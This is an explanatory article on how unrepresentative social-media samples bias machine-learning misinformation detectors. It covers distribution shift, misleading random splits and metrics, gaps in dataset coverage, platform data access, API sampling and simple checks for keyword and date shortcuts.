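# Selection bias from unrepresentative social-media samples in machine-learning misinformation detectors

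## How an unrepresentative sample misleads a misinformation detector

A misinformation detector is a machine-learning model that assigns a truth or reliability label to a claim, post, article, account or publisher. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, then run it on content that nobody has checked. The content it is meant to handle, such as every public post on a platform in any language and on any subject, is its target population. The labelled examples are a small and unrepresentative part of that population because they tend to come from a few platforms and news events, and from the claims that fact-checkers picked up. A detector can therefore do very well on new examples of the same kind and badly on the rest of the target population.

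This problem is hard to see in published scores. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 papers on misinformation detection. They found that about 70% of the papers with performance figures reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task, but that the datasets often did not represent real-world settings and the methods generalised poorly to content unlike their training data.

### What a detector takes in and puts out

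A detector that checks a single claim takes as input a statement with at least a subject, a predicate and an object. It typically looks for support or contradiction in a reference source, such as a database of facts or a collection of statements that fact-checkers have already rated. A full article contains too many statements for that, so every article-level method in Xiao and Mayer's review relied on proxies: emotional tone, word frequencies, writing style, or similarity to a known rumour. A post falls somewhere between the two, since its text may contain only one claim but the detector can also use the account's reputation and other users' replies.

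An account classifier uses profile details, account age and posting behaviour to label an account as, for example, a "bot" or "state-run troll", but it does not judge whether any particular post is true. A publisher-level detector rates a whole news site based on its text, web address, hosting arrangements or audience. Developers often copy the publisher's label onto every article from that site, because rating a few hundred publishers takes far less work than checking many thousands of articles. This makes the article labels noisy. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) point out in *Yesterday's News* that an article can consist mostly of accurate statements and still contain one blatant lie, and that a publisher's articles need not all deserve the publisher's label.

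The labels also differ in form. *Fake News Detection* (Kuntur, Wróblewska and colleagues, 2025) lists datasets with between two labels (fake, real) and six (from "pants on fire" to "true"). Many detectors compute a score between 0 and 1 for each item and flag those that reach a threshold, usually 0.5. The rest of this section considers only the simplest case, a detector that either flags a post as false or passes it as true.

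To build a misinformation detector, developers split a labelled dataset into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters. They keep the test set out of training and compare the model's output on it with the known labels. They use the resulting score to estimate performance on the target population, which is reasonable only if the test set resembles that population.

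### Selection bias

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the sample and the target population caused by how the sample was chosen. To state it exactly, let x be everything the detector receives about a post, y the post's true label, and S an indicator that equals 1 if the post enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. In the target population, posts and labels follow the distribution P(x, y). The detector trains on P(x, y | S = 1). Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use this formulation, and Bayes' rule connects the two distributions:

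P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1)

The fraction on the right compares one post's chance of entering the dataset with the average chance. A post with twice the average chance appears twice as often as it should. If all posts had the same chance, the fraction would always be 1 and there would be no bias. If some posts have no chance, perhaps because no fact-checker reads their language, the dataset will contain none of them. Importance weighting corrects for bias by counting under-sampled posts more heavily, but it cannot correct for these posts because there are none in the dataset to count.

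S may also depend on causes outside x. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) calls these causes U. In its example, the sample is one hospital's patients, the target is the US population, and U covers income, education and disability status. For a post, U might be the number of users who reported it, which a text-only detector never receives.

According to *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, selection is harmless if x contains every predictor of the label, the model is flexible enough to express the true relation, and selection depends on x alone. A classifier built at one clinic would then work at another. Misinformation detectors are unlikely to meet the first condition. The sentence "the bridge is closed" reads the same whether it is true or false, so a model that reads only the text has to rely on features that tend to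 accompany falsehood, and these can easily differ from one sample to the next.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is applied to. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) distinguish three kinds according to which probabilities change.

**A change in content** (covariate shift) alters P(x) but not P(y | x). In 2017 Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters, and longer posts became more common. Length by itself did not make a post more or less likely to be false. A detector trained on short posts may still do worse, because its training data contained few long ones.

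**A change in the share of false items** (prior probability shift) alters P(y) but not the features typical of false posts or of true ones. This happens when developers train on equal numbers of true and false posts and then run the detector on a feed where 2% of posts are false. The detector's scores then overstate the chance that a post is false. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70% chance of falsehood in the balanced dataset, it corresponds to about a 4.5% chance in that feed.

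**A change in what a feature implies about truth** (concept shift) alters P(y | x) itself. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) report that in a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo, 3% of the items from 2010–2017 that named Donald Trump were fake, compared with 67% of those from 2018. A model trained on the earlier years could learn to treat the name as a sign of truth, which would mislead it on the 2018 items. The counts are small (29 items in the earlier period, 144 in the later), and they cannot show whether the news changed or the collectors gathered different items, but either change would mislead the detector.

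The effect of selection depends on how posts enter the dataset. If entry depends only on content, the probability of a label given a post's content, P(y | x), stays the same. If collectors take a fixed number of false posts and a fixed number of true ones, each at random, the share of false posts changes but the mix of posts within each class does not. A harder problem arises when entry depends on content and label together, for instance when false posts come from one kind of source and true posts from another. Features can then predict the label inside the dataset but not outside it.

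### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually obtain a test set by a random split, shuffling the dataset and holding out a fixed fraction. Both parts then share the same events, sources and period, and both follow P(x, y | S = 1). Cortes and colleagues' theory assumes that the training sample is biased but the test points come from the true distribution, and a random split of a biased dataset doesn't provide such test points. A bigger dataset doesn't help, because a larger test set only measures performance on the wrong population more precisely.

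Near-duplicate posts can also inflate a detector's test score. Ten users may post nearly the same sentence about a rumour, and a random split will put some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, describe how a model can then score well by interpolating between close neighbours. On five text-classification datasets, they compared random splits with splits designed to make the test set unlike the training set, and accuracy (averaged over classes) fell by up to 36.1 points. Those splits are deliberately hard, so the drop does not predict how much accuracy a detector would lose on a real platform. Dissimilarity also does not always reduce accuracy, since one split separated short sentences from long ones almost perfectly without lowering it. Still, *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that random splits consistently overestimated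 performance at test time across a range of language tasks.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) count a test set from the wrong distribution as a form of data leakage, which they define as spurious relationships that arise from how researchers collect, sample or process data. One of their examples is an autism prediction study that excluded borderline cases. These are often the hardest to diagnose, so the remaining test set was probably too easy. A misinformation dataset that drops every post whose truth annotators could not settle has much the same defect, and a random train-test split will not reveal it.

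### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset, but not elsewhere, because of how the data were collected. Suppose a team wants to detect false posts about floods. It takes 5,000 false posts from a fact-checker's archive and 5,000 true ones from the accounts of three newspapers. Of the newspaper posts, 98% end with "Read more", a phrase that appears in only 1% of the false posts. A model that flags every post without "Read more" labels 98.5% of the dataset correctly without using any information about floods.

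On a random split the model will score about the same, because the newspapers supplied the true posts in the test set too. If the phrase appears in 5% of both true and false posts on the platform at large, the model will flag 95% of each, because it has learned to recognise three newspapers. Real shortcuts are often less visible, such as a house style spread over many words, but they arise in the same way.

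### Metrics and the share of false posts

How well a detector appears to perform depends on the metric. Recall is the share of false posts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of true posts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are false. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On a balanced test set of 10,000 posts, it flags 4,500 false posts and 500 true ones, so its precision is 0.90. On 10,000 posts of which only 2% are false, the same detector catches 180 of the 200 false posts but wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 true ones. Its precision falls to 180 / 1,160, or about 0.16, which means roughly five out of six flags are wrong.

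| Metric | What it measures | 50% false | 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of false posts flagged | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are false | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts labelled correctly | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall on false posts and recall on true posts | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Macro F1 | Mean of the F1 scores of the two classes | 0.90 | 0.61 |
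| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Agreement between output and labels, from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Accuracy stays level here only because the two error rates are equal. In general, it changes with the share of false posts, and it can be high even for a detector that flags nothing. Such a detector would be 98% accurate on the second set, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that two different formulas are called macro F1. The second, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, would give 0.70 here instead of 0.61.

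The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false post receives a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so it does not change if only the share of false posts changes. For the same reason, it does not measure precision, which Chicco and Jurman (2023) criticize in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. They prefer the MCC, which is high only when precision, recall and the corresponding rates for the other class are all high. But Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind your prevalence!* that the MCC depends on the share of positives, so MCC values from datasets with different shares are not comparable. It is safest to report recall and the false positive rate together with the share of false posts, so that readers can calculate precision for any other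 share.

That share may be hard to measure. Xiao and Mayer cite a study of news about the 2016 US election in which the measured share of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference list the researchers used. The example detector's precision would be 0.16 at a share of 2% and 0.86 at 40%. For its precision to reach 0.90 at a share of 2%, with recall unchanged, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%.

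The arithmetic above holds the error rates fixed, which is correct if the dataset and the platform differ only in their share of false posts. But selection bias can change the error rates too. Suppose that on current posts the detector catches 60% of false posts and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If 2% of posts are false, its precision drops to about 0.06. Using outdated error rates also distorts estimates of how much misinformation is circulating. González and colleagues describe a standard correction for these estimates, which subtracts the false positive rate from the share of posts flagged and divides the result by recall minus the false positive rate. The correction recovers the true 2% when it uses the current error rates, but gives 13.5% when it uses the 90% recall and 10% false positive rate from the biased test set.

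## What existing datasets cover and how posts get into them

Before choosing a dataset, a team building a detector should write down its target population, starting with the unit. *Sampling Twitter users for social science research* (Vicente, 2023) distinguishes tweets, accounts and users as separate populations on Twitter. One person can run several accounts, and several employees can share one business account. A random sample of tweets represents users poorly because it overrepresents those who tweet most. The team should also specify the platforms, languages, media types, subjects and dates, and whether each post counts once or in proportion to its views.

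Suppose a detector's target population is every public German-language post on X, Telegram and TikTok in 2027, text or video, with each post counted once. Survey researchers would want a sampling frame, a list of all the units that could be sampled. Only the three companies could compile such a list, and the posts do not exist yet. The team building the detector has to train it on older posts that other people collected for their own purposes, so it needs to know how much those posts differ from the target population.

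### Platforms and events

*A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined 36 studies that used machine learning to find fake news, spam or fake accounts. Nineteen used Twitter, nine Instagram, three Facebook and three Reddit. One used the Chinese platform Weibo, and two combined several sources.

Of the 36 studies, 20 covered particular events, groups or phenomena and were not designed to represent social media users at large. Ten used more general samples, usually from one platform. Liu and colleagues describe the other six as attempting wider coverage, but they use that description loosely, since one of the six took more than 15,000 news items from Facebook alone.

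One study in the largest group collected 15,952 tweets about six misinformation events during crises, each within a set period, for an average of about 2,700 tweets per event. Tweets about the same rumour repeat names, places and phrases, so the sample is closer to six examples than to sixteen thousand for learning what false posts about a seventh crisis will look like. Another study began with data from over 54 million Twitter accounts and narrowed it to tweets on three trending topics.

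These counts partly reflect how Liu and colleagues searched. Their query required the name of Twitter, Facebook, Instagram or Reddit, so a study of Telegram or TikTok could turn up only if it also mentioned one of those four. They accepted only papers in English and excluded studies of private accounts. Their review included more studies of fake accounts (15) than of fake news (12), which may help explain why Instagram ranks second. The review is good evidence that researchers rarely try to sample a whole platform, but weaker evidence about which platforms they neglect. Nearly 95% of the papers acknowledged the limits of their samples, so most researchers seem to be aware of the problem.

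### Old data and familiar topics

Xiao and Mayer surveyed 248 papers and found that much of the field trains on old material. About half of the papers on single claims used LIAR or other data from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. LIAR contains about 12,800 political statements from 2007 to 2016. Papers citing it came out an average of two years after its release, when its newest statements were about three years old and its oldest more than ten.

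Among papers on detecting misinformation in whole articles, 44% reused years-old public datasets. The other 56% built their own, for example by paying crowdworkers to write false stories, altering details in true ones, or combining articles from reputable outlets with satire. These methods produce labelled text cheaply, but none of them samples what people share.

The topics are also narrow. In 42% of the article-level papers, researchers chose one or more stories, such as the 2016 US presidential election or the Boston Marathon bombing, then trained and tested on articles about the same stories. Xiao and Mayer accept this as a way to compare classifiers on a closed dataset. They object to using it as evidence that a classifier can catch falsehoods in breaking news, the use researchers usually advertise, because nobody has yet labelled any articles on a breaking topic.

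Researchers usually build account classifiers from a published list of known trolls. Two widely used lists came from the US government, which drew on information it did not publish, so researchers who train on these accounts cannot find out which similar accounts the investigators missed or left out.

The data are often unavailable. Xiao and Mayer tried to locate data and code for 50 papers, 36 of which analysed tweets. They found complete data or methods for 14 on their own. They contacted 27 authors about the rest; nine replied, and six supplied code or part of a dataset. Their survey covers well-cited work on English text, so the results could be better or worse for less prominent papers and other languages.

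### Subjects, languages and media types

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) gathered 75 public datasets in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. They found the first 28 through Google Scholar and the others largely by following references from frequently cited papers, which favours datasets that are already well known. The figures below are counts of the entries in their catalogue.

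| Feature | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| Subject | 17 Covid-19, 4 other health, 15 politics or elections, 30 mixed, 9 other |
| Language | 50 English only, 4 one other language, 18 several languages, 3 none listed |
| Medium | 36 short claims, 26 news articles (some with posts), 7 social media posts, 3 videos, 2 images, 1 Wikipedia text |

The English count is slightly too high because it includes BanFakeNews, a collection of news in Bangla. The catalogue gives dates for only 39 of the 75 datasets, and the most recent material in those is from October 2023, more than three years before the posts in the German example. Thibault and colleagues searched only for publications up to 2024, so newer datasets may exist, but a newcomer is most likely to find the ones in the catalogue.

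A dataset's size can also be misleading. AntiVax contains 15.5 million tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, but only 15,073 of them, about one in a thousand, have labels. Other large datasets contain no posts. For FEVER, annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from the 50,000 most popular Wikipedia pages. Such claims may help a model learn to compare a statement with evidence, but they contain little information about how people phrase rumours.

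For the German example, the catalogue has two German-only datasets. DeFaktS has about 20,000 labelled posts from X, on subjects that include the war in Ukraine, elections and inflation. FANG-COVID has 41,242 news articles about Covid-19 from February 2020 to March 2021. DeFaktS covers one of the three platforms and FANG-COVID covers none of them. Neither dataset contains video.

### Four gaps

**Private messaging** is the hardest gap to fill, because researchers cannot search private chats and have good reasons not to collect them. Liu and colleagues excluded studies of private accounts for privacy reasons. Developers of a detector for private groups therefore have to train it on public posts, and they may have no way to check how well it works on private messages.

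The catalogue contains little short video. Of its three video-only datasets, FCV-2018 has 380 videos. The other two, Celeb-DF and DeepfakeTIMIT, contain deepfakes, and their labels record whether a face is genuine. A genuine recording of someone recommending a useless medicine would therefore be labelled real.

**Smaller languages** appear mostly in multilingual collections, which have few items per language. FakeCovid has 7,623 items in 40 languages, an average of about 190 per language. ESOC Covid-19 has 5,613 items, all misinformation, in 35 languages, an average of about 160. Small languages probably have fewer items than these averages, since a few large languages usually supply most of the items.

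**Unverifiable posts** are common on any platform: predictions, vague accusations, personal stories, or remarks that make sense only to someone who has read the whole thread. Some datasets leave these out, while others give them a truth label anyway. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. A few datasets mark the problem. LIAR-New, for instance, records whether each claim is possible, hard or impossible to verify from its text. A detector trained without such labels has no examples of posts on which it should withhold judgement.

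### A German Telegram dataset

*MisinfoTeleGraph* (Kalkbrenner, Solopova et al., 2025) aims to fill part of the gap in coverage of messaging apps and languages other than English. It starts from 5.7 million messages posted in 13,845 German Telegram channels between October 2022 and May 2024. The channels are public, so the dataset excludes private chats. It also records views, subscriber numbers and which messages users forwarded between channels.

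Labelling 5.7 million messages by hand was impractical, so the team assembled about 10,900 fact-checks and newspaper articles and converted these and the messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If a message and an article had a similarity score above 0.7, the message received the article's label. The paper gives the number of resulting labelled pairs as 742, 868 or 873 in different places. The team then checked the matches by hand and kept 589 according to one passage and 651 according to another.

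Only 742 messages have labels, about one in 7,700. The labelled messages are also unusual, because each resembles something that a fact-checker or newspaper had already written about. A false message on a subject that no German newsroom covered could not get a label. Of the 742 labelled messages, 632 (85%) count as misinformation, but this does not show the share in the channels as a whole.

The matching also confused claims about deaths from vaccination with claims about deaths from Covid-19, and it could not distinguish messages that described Israel as starting the violence from those that described Hamas as starting it. Manual checking removes wrong matches but cannot recover messages that the matching missed.

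Kalkbrenner and colleagues' best model, which used the forwarding network, reached an MCC of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for a model that used only the text. However, the dataset has only 110 factual messages to split between training and testing, and the team warns that forwarded and lightly edited copies of messages may have ended up in both sets. The 5.7 million messages are useful for studying German Telegram, but the labelled sample is small and selective.

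### Access to platforms

A post passes through several filters before it reaches a dataset, and the first is whether researchers can get data from the platform at all. Twitter used to be unusually open, with free access through several APIs (application programming interfaces, which let programs request data). This is probably the main reason so many datasets consist of tweets.

Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026, a British expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

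Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to some of their data. A service counts as very large if it has more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that about 25 services had met this threshold by September 2026. The European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Smaller platforms have fewer obligations under the law.

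In practice the right has delivered little so far. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners asked six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, first in December 2024 and again in October 2025. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* describes the outcome:

| Platform | What the researchers received |
|---|---|
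| LinkedIn | The random sample they had asked for |
| TikTok, YouTube | Access to an API, which required extra work to produce comparable data |
| Facebook, Instagram, X | Neither, so they used the platforms' search functions and third-party tools |

Researchers may get more access to X. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted the company's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave it six months, until January 2027, to carry the plan out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). A team that needs posts from X before then may not be able to get a random sample.

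### What the interface returns

Even with access, researchers may receive only some of the posts they ask for. Twitter's free Streaming API returned tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or accounts, up to 1% of all tweets at that moment. If more tweets matched, Twitter chose which ones to return by a method it did not disclose.

In *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) compared Twitter's free Streaming API with the Firehose, a costly feed of every public tweet. For four weeks from December 2011, they collected tweets about Syria from both, using identical search terms. The Streaming API returned 528,592 tweets, and the Firehose 1,280,344. On an average day the free feed contained 43.5% of the tweets in the full one, and this share fell when the number of matching tweets rose. A dataset built from the Streaming API therefore loses the largest share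 of posts at the busiest times, when many rumours spread.

The losses were also uneven across tweets. The free feed contained 90% of tweets with a location tag but only about 41% of all tweets. Morstatter and colleagues attribute this to the map area in their search. Outside that area, coverage of tagged tweets dropped to 39%. Their search settings had thus more than doubled some tweets' chance of inclusion. They could discover this only because they had paid for the Firehose.

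They also checked whether the missing tweets mattered by drawing random samples from the Firehose, each the same size as the Streaming API's sample. The random samples reproduced the ranking of the ten most common hashtags well. The Streaming API often did not, and its ranking sometimes ran opposite to the true one. Losing more than half of the tweets would have done little harm if Twitter had dropped them at random.

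Twitter also ran a Sample API, which provided 1% of all tweets without any search terms. *When is it Biased?* (2014) compared the sample's hashtag rankings with those of the full feed, concluded that the sample was random, and used it to detect periods when the Streaming API was biased. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) later showed that selection was not random, because it depended on the millisecond at which a tweet reached Twitter's servers. A tweet entered the sample if it arrived between milliseconds 657 and 666 of any second.

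This rule is harmless for people, who do not time their tweets to the millisecond, but programs can exploit it. The researchers used 100 accounts to send about 21,000 tweets timed to hit the window. Of these, 15,207 entered the sample, compared with about 210 expected from a fair draw. In one experiment, 1,222 such tweets quadrupled the apparent activity around #trump.

Bots can also hit or miss the window by accident. A test bot that tweeted every 42 seconds sent 4,512 tweets, and none entered the sample because they kept arriving at about the same point within the second. Other automated accounts happened to coincide with the window and appeared far too often. The two studies are compatible, since overall hashtag counts can look right while individual accounts are heavily over- or under-represented. This imbalance between accounts is the serious problem for an account classifier, because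 bots taken from this feed would include too many that happen to hit the window and hardly any that miss it.

The free feeds are gone, but researchers still use datasets built from them. Twitter15's real news tweets, for example, came from Twitter's free stream.

### Keywords and popularity

Most dataset builders find posts by searching for particular words, so posts without those words are left out. TruthSeeker2023 contains 180,000 tweets, collected by searching for keywords from 1,400 claims that PolitiFact had rated, or almost 130 tweets per claim. Tweets that repeat one of these claims in slang instead of the keywords, or in a picture with no caption, are missing from the data.

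The choice of search terms also affects the share of false posts in a dataset. Science Feedback used about 100 terms per language, in three groups. Neutral terms, such as "migrants", occur in all kinds of sources. Ambiguous terms, such as "vaccine side effects", occur in both misleading posts and medical reporting. Terms in the third group, such as "climate scam", occur mainly in false or misleading claims. Half of the terms were neutral, and half came from the other two groups. This balance keeps the search from returning only misinformation, but it doesn't fix the proportion of posts from each group, because a single neutral word can return more posts than a dozen rare phrases. The partners also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove posts about sport, entertainment and gossip, so the sample also depends on which posts the model classified as relevant.

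Researchers also commonly filter posts by popularity. Some start from trending topics. Others need posts with many shares or replies because their detector analyses how a post spreads. In either case, the detector is trained on posts that are already popular. This may suit a platform that wants to limit the damage from widely seen falsehoods, but not one that wants to catch falsehoods early, when they have few shares.

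Science Feedback weighted its final sample by views, so a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. A sample weighted this way represents what people see, and each post found has a known chance of selection. A fixed cut-off, such as 100 shares, instead excludes every post below it.

### Fact-checkers' choices and deletion

Many datasets take their labels from fact-checkers, who can examine only a small part of what circulates. Twelve of the claims datasets that Thibault and colleagues collected came from fact-checking or other reliable websites. The claims in LIAR and LIAR-New concern US politics because their source, PolitiFact, covers that subject. Fact-checkers also have more reason to investigate a claim that looks false and matters to many people than an accurate remark or an obscure lie. Whether a claim enters a dataset therefore depends on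 both its content and its truth, which is the harder kind of selection bias.

Finally, a post must still be available when somebody collects the data. Users delete posts or make their accounts private, and platforms remove some posts for breaking their rules. If false posts disappear faster than true ones, a late collection will contain too few of them, and those that remain may be the milder cases. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) shows one way to measure the loss. It collected old tweets again through Twitter's Academic API and used the error messages to identify those that had been deleted or belonged to private accounts.

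Datasets can also continue to lose posts after publication. Some Twitter datasets contain only the tweets' ID numbers, so each new user has to download the text. Two teams that use the same dataset a year apart may therefore train on different posts. Downloading the tweets has also been harder since 2023.

### How the filters multiply

The filters' effects multiply, even though each filter may look tolerable by itself. The example below compares German text posts that make a false claim about an election with short German videos that promote a useless cure. The figures are invented, and each is the chance that a post passes a filter, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

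| Filter | Election text | Cure video |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have access to the platform's data | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The interface returns the post | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The post matches a keyword | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| It is popular enough | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A fact-checker has rated its claim | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| It is still online at collection | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Chance of entering the dataset** | **0.0504** | **0.00036** |

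An election post is 140 times as likely to enter the dataset as a cure video, although no single filter favours it by more than a factor of ten. Two of the filters favour the video. The interface drops more election posts because they come in bursts, and more election posts disappear before collection.

If the platforms carry 10,000 such election posts and 100,000 such videos, the dataset will contain about 504 of the election posts and 36 of the videos. The videos make up 91% of these false posts on the platforms but less than 7% in the dataset. A detector that caught every election post and missed every video would catch 93% of the false posts in the dataset but only about 9% of those on the platforms.

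With 36 videos, a team could at least notice the problem and give them more weight, although each would have to represent almost 2,800 others. If the search tool could not read speech in videos and the captions never contained a keyword, the third figure and the total would both be zero. To find out which case applies, the team needs a record of how many posts of each kind entered and left each step. The team can test the keyword step fairly easily by counting how many relevant posts in a small random sample the search terms would have missed. The fact-checking step is harder to test because the team would have to check claims that no fact-checker has rated.

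## Checking a dataset for shortcuts before training

Few public datasets include a record of how many posts each filter removed, but a team can still look for traces of the filters in the finished data with little computing power. Thibault and colleagues ran three checks of this kind on the claims datasets in their catalogue and on some collections of longer texts, and released a toolkit for them called CDL-DQA. The first check measures how well a few common words predict the label, and the second measures how well the date does. In the third, people judge whether the text contains enough information to check the claim.

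### Keywords

The keyword check represents each post only by which of the dataset's 40 most frequent words it contains. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, is trained to predict the label from those words and scored on held-out posts. These words carry almost no information about whether a particular claim is true, so a good score suggests that the label depends on the topic or the source.

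The measure is macro F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. The baseline guesses labels at random, in proportion to their frequencies. If 70% of posts are false, it labels a random 70% of posts false, so its precision and recall are both about 70% on false posts and 30% on true ones. The two F1 scores average 50, whatever the share of false posts.

Thibault and colleagues give keyword scores for 26 claims datasets. The keyword score beats the baseline on seven of them, and on six of those by more than ten points. The table lists these seven and four others in which the date predicted the label well. A dash means the paper gives no score.

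| Dataset | Keyword score | Baseline | Date or tweet-ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | 82.2 | 50.0 | – |
| MM-COVID | 77.1 | 51.2 | – |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 66.8 | 50.0 | – |
| Twitter16 | 66.4 | 43.3 | 95.9 |
| Twitter15 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 85.6 |
| CoAID | 60.9 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| FibVID | 53.3 | 49.6 | 62.2 |
| X-Fact | 45.8 | 49.8 | 61.5 |
| Rumors | 45.6 | 51.3 | 74.2 |
| ClaimsKG | 44.0 | 50.1 | 62.3 |
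| MediaEval | – | – | 72.2 |

The most predictive words can reveal how a dataset was put together. In IFND, a collection of Indian news, 9,367 of the 9,384 items containing "fact" are false, and so are 2,812 of the 2,871 containing "viral". IFND's true items come from ordinary news outlets, while many of its false ones come from fact-checkers' columns. The two words probably come from fact-checkers' headlines debunking viral videos or photos. A detector trained on IFND may therefore learn to flag debunkings as misinformation.

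Some collections of longer texts have even higher keyword scores, with ISOT Fake News and BanFakeNews both at 91.8 and TI-CNN at 89.1. All of ISOT's true articles come from Reuters, and its false ones come from websites that PolitiFact identified as unreliable, so a model can do well by recognising Reuters's vocabulary.

Eighteen of the 26 claims datasets score below the baseline. This happens because a forest gives nearly every post the more common label when the words do little to predict the label, and that produces a lower macro F1 than random guessing. In DeFaktS, the German dataset from X, about 59% of the posts labelled true or false are true. Calling every post true would give a macro F1 of 37.0, and the forest scored 37.1.

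A low score is less reassuring when one label is rare. More than 99% of FakeCovid's true-or-false items are false, so a forest can score 49.8 by labeling every item false. The forest's score of 49.9 doesn't rule out shortcuts, because identifying the few true items would barely reduce its training error. For a dataset this imbalanced, a team should give the two labels equal total weight when training the forest, or measure the AUC instead.

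### Dates and tweet IDs

The date check uses the same kind of forest with only the date as input. If a dataset of tweets has no dates, the first three digits of each tweet's ID can replace them, because Twitter's IDs have included the time since late 2010. The leading bits of each 64-bit ID count the milliseconds since 4 November 2010, and the last 22 bits identify the machine that issued the ID and the tweet's place in that machine's sequence. The ID is therefore roughly the number of milliseconds multiplied by 2²² (about 4.2 million).

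Tweets from August 2011 to May 2018 mostly have 18-digit IDs. The third digit of these IDs changes about every 2.8 days (10¹⁵ / 2²² milliseconds), so the first three digits date a tweet to within three days. Later tweets have 19-digit IDs, whose first three digits narrow the date only to about four weeks, so it is better to use the first four.

Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) introduced the test in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*. On the four-label version of Twitter15, where random guessing scores about 25, a forest given only the first three digits of the tweet ID scored 80.1, compared with 91.0 for the best detector at the time. The first two digits were enough to distinguish ordinary tweets from rumours almost perfectly (F1 of 99.4). The problem was less severe in FakeNewsNet, where two digits gave 77.3 on the PolitiFact part and 65.8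 on the celebrity news, against a baseline of about 50.

Removing the date from the input doesn't prevent a detector from learning which periods the false posts came from. Politicians' names and references to current events still reveal roughly when someone wrote a post.

Thibault and colleagues extended the check to 15 claims datasets and four collections of longer texts. Twitter16 did worst among the claims datasets, scoring 95.9 from the ID alone. MediaEval scored 72.2 because its tweets concern only 11 events and the date often identifies which one. Among the longer texts, BanFakeNews reached 98.3, ISOT 87.7 and TI-CNN 78.1.

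Four datasets of Covid-19 tweets scored below 47, but all four date from 2020 or later, when the first three digits of a tweet's ID stay the same for about four weeks. One dataset, CMU-MisCOV19, contains tweets from three days. IDs from two of those days, 15 and 24 June 2020, begin with the same three digits, so the forest could not have separated the tweets from those two days.

### TruthSeeker2023

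The TruthSeeker2023 dataset is balanced overall but still contains strong shortcuts. According to the University of New Brunswick's *TruthSeeker 2023*, the dataset's builders searched for tweets matching 700 true and 700 false PolitiFact items. Crowdworkers then judged whether each tweet agreed with the original item, and the builders derived the tweet's label from the majority answer.

About 51% of the tweets are true, so the labels are close to evenly split. The split for individual politicians is very different:

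| Word in the tweet | Labelled true | Labelled false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 44 | 10,620 | 99.6% |
| Harris | 0 | 2,584 | 100% |
| Trump | 6,229 | 3,651 | 37% |

The collection method probably explains much of this. Tweets collected for the same PolitiFact item contain the same search keywords, and most of them probably have the same label. At the dataset's average of almost 130 tweets per item, the Biden tweets would come from only about 80 items and the Harris tweets from about 20. The builders balanced true and false items across the whole dataset but not for each politician, and the search then multiplied the imbalance by collecting many tweets per item.

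A rule that flags every tweet naming Biden would be right 99.6% of the time on this dataset. On a live platform, it would also flag accurate reports of what he said or signed, and tweets disputing false rumours about him. It would also treat the two parties' politicians differently. As with other shortcuts, a random split would not expose the error.

The keyword forest's overall score of 66.8 understates the problem for these tweets, because it averages over thousands of others that mention none of the three politicians. A team should also list the words most skewed toward one label and count the posts containing each. TruthSeeker2023 includes the search keywords for every tweet, so the team can test those directly.

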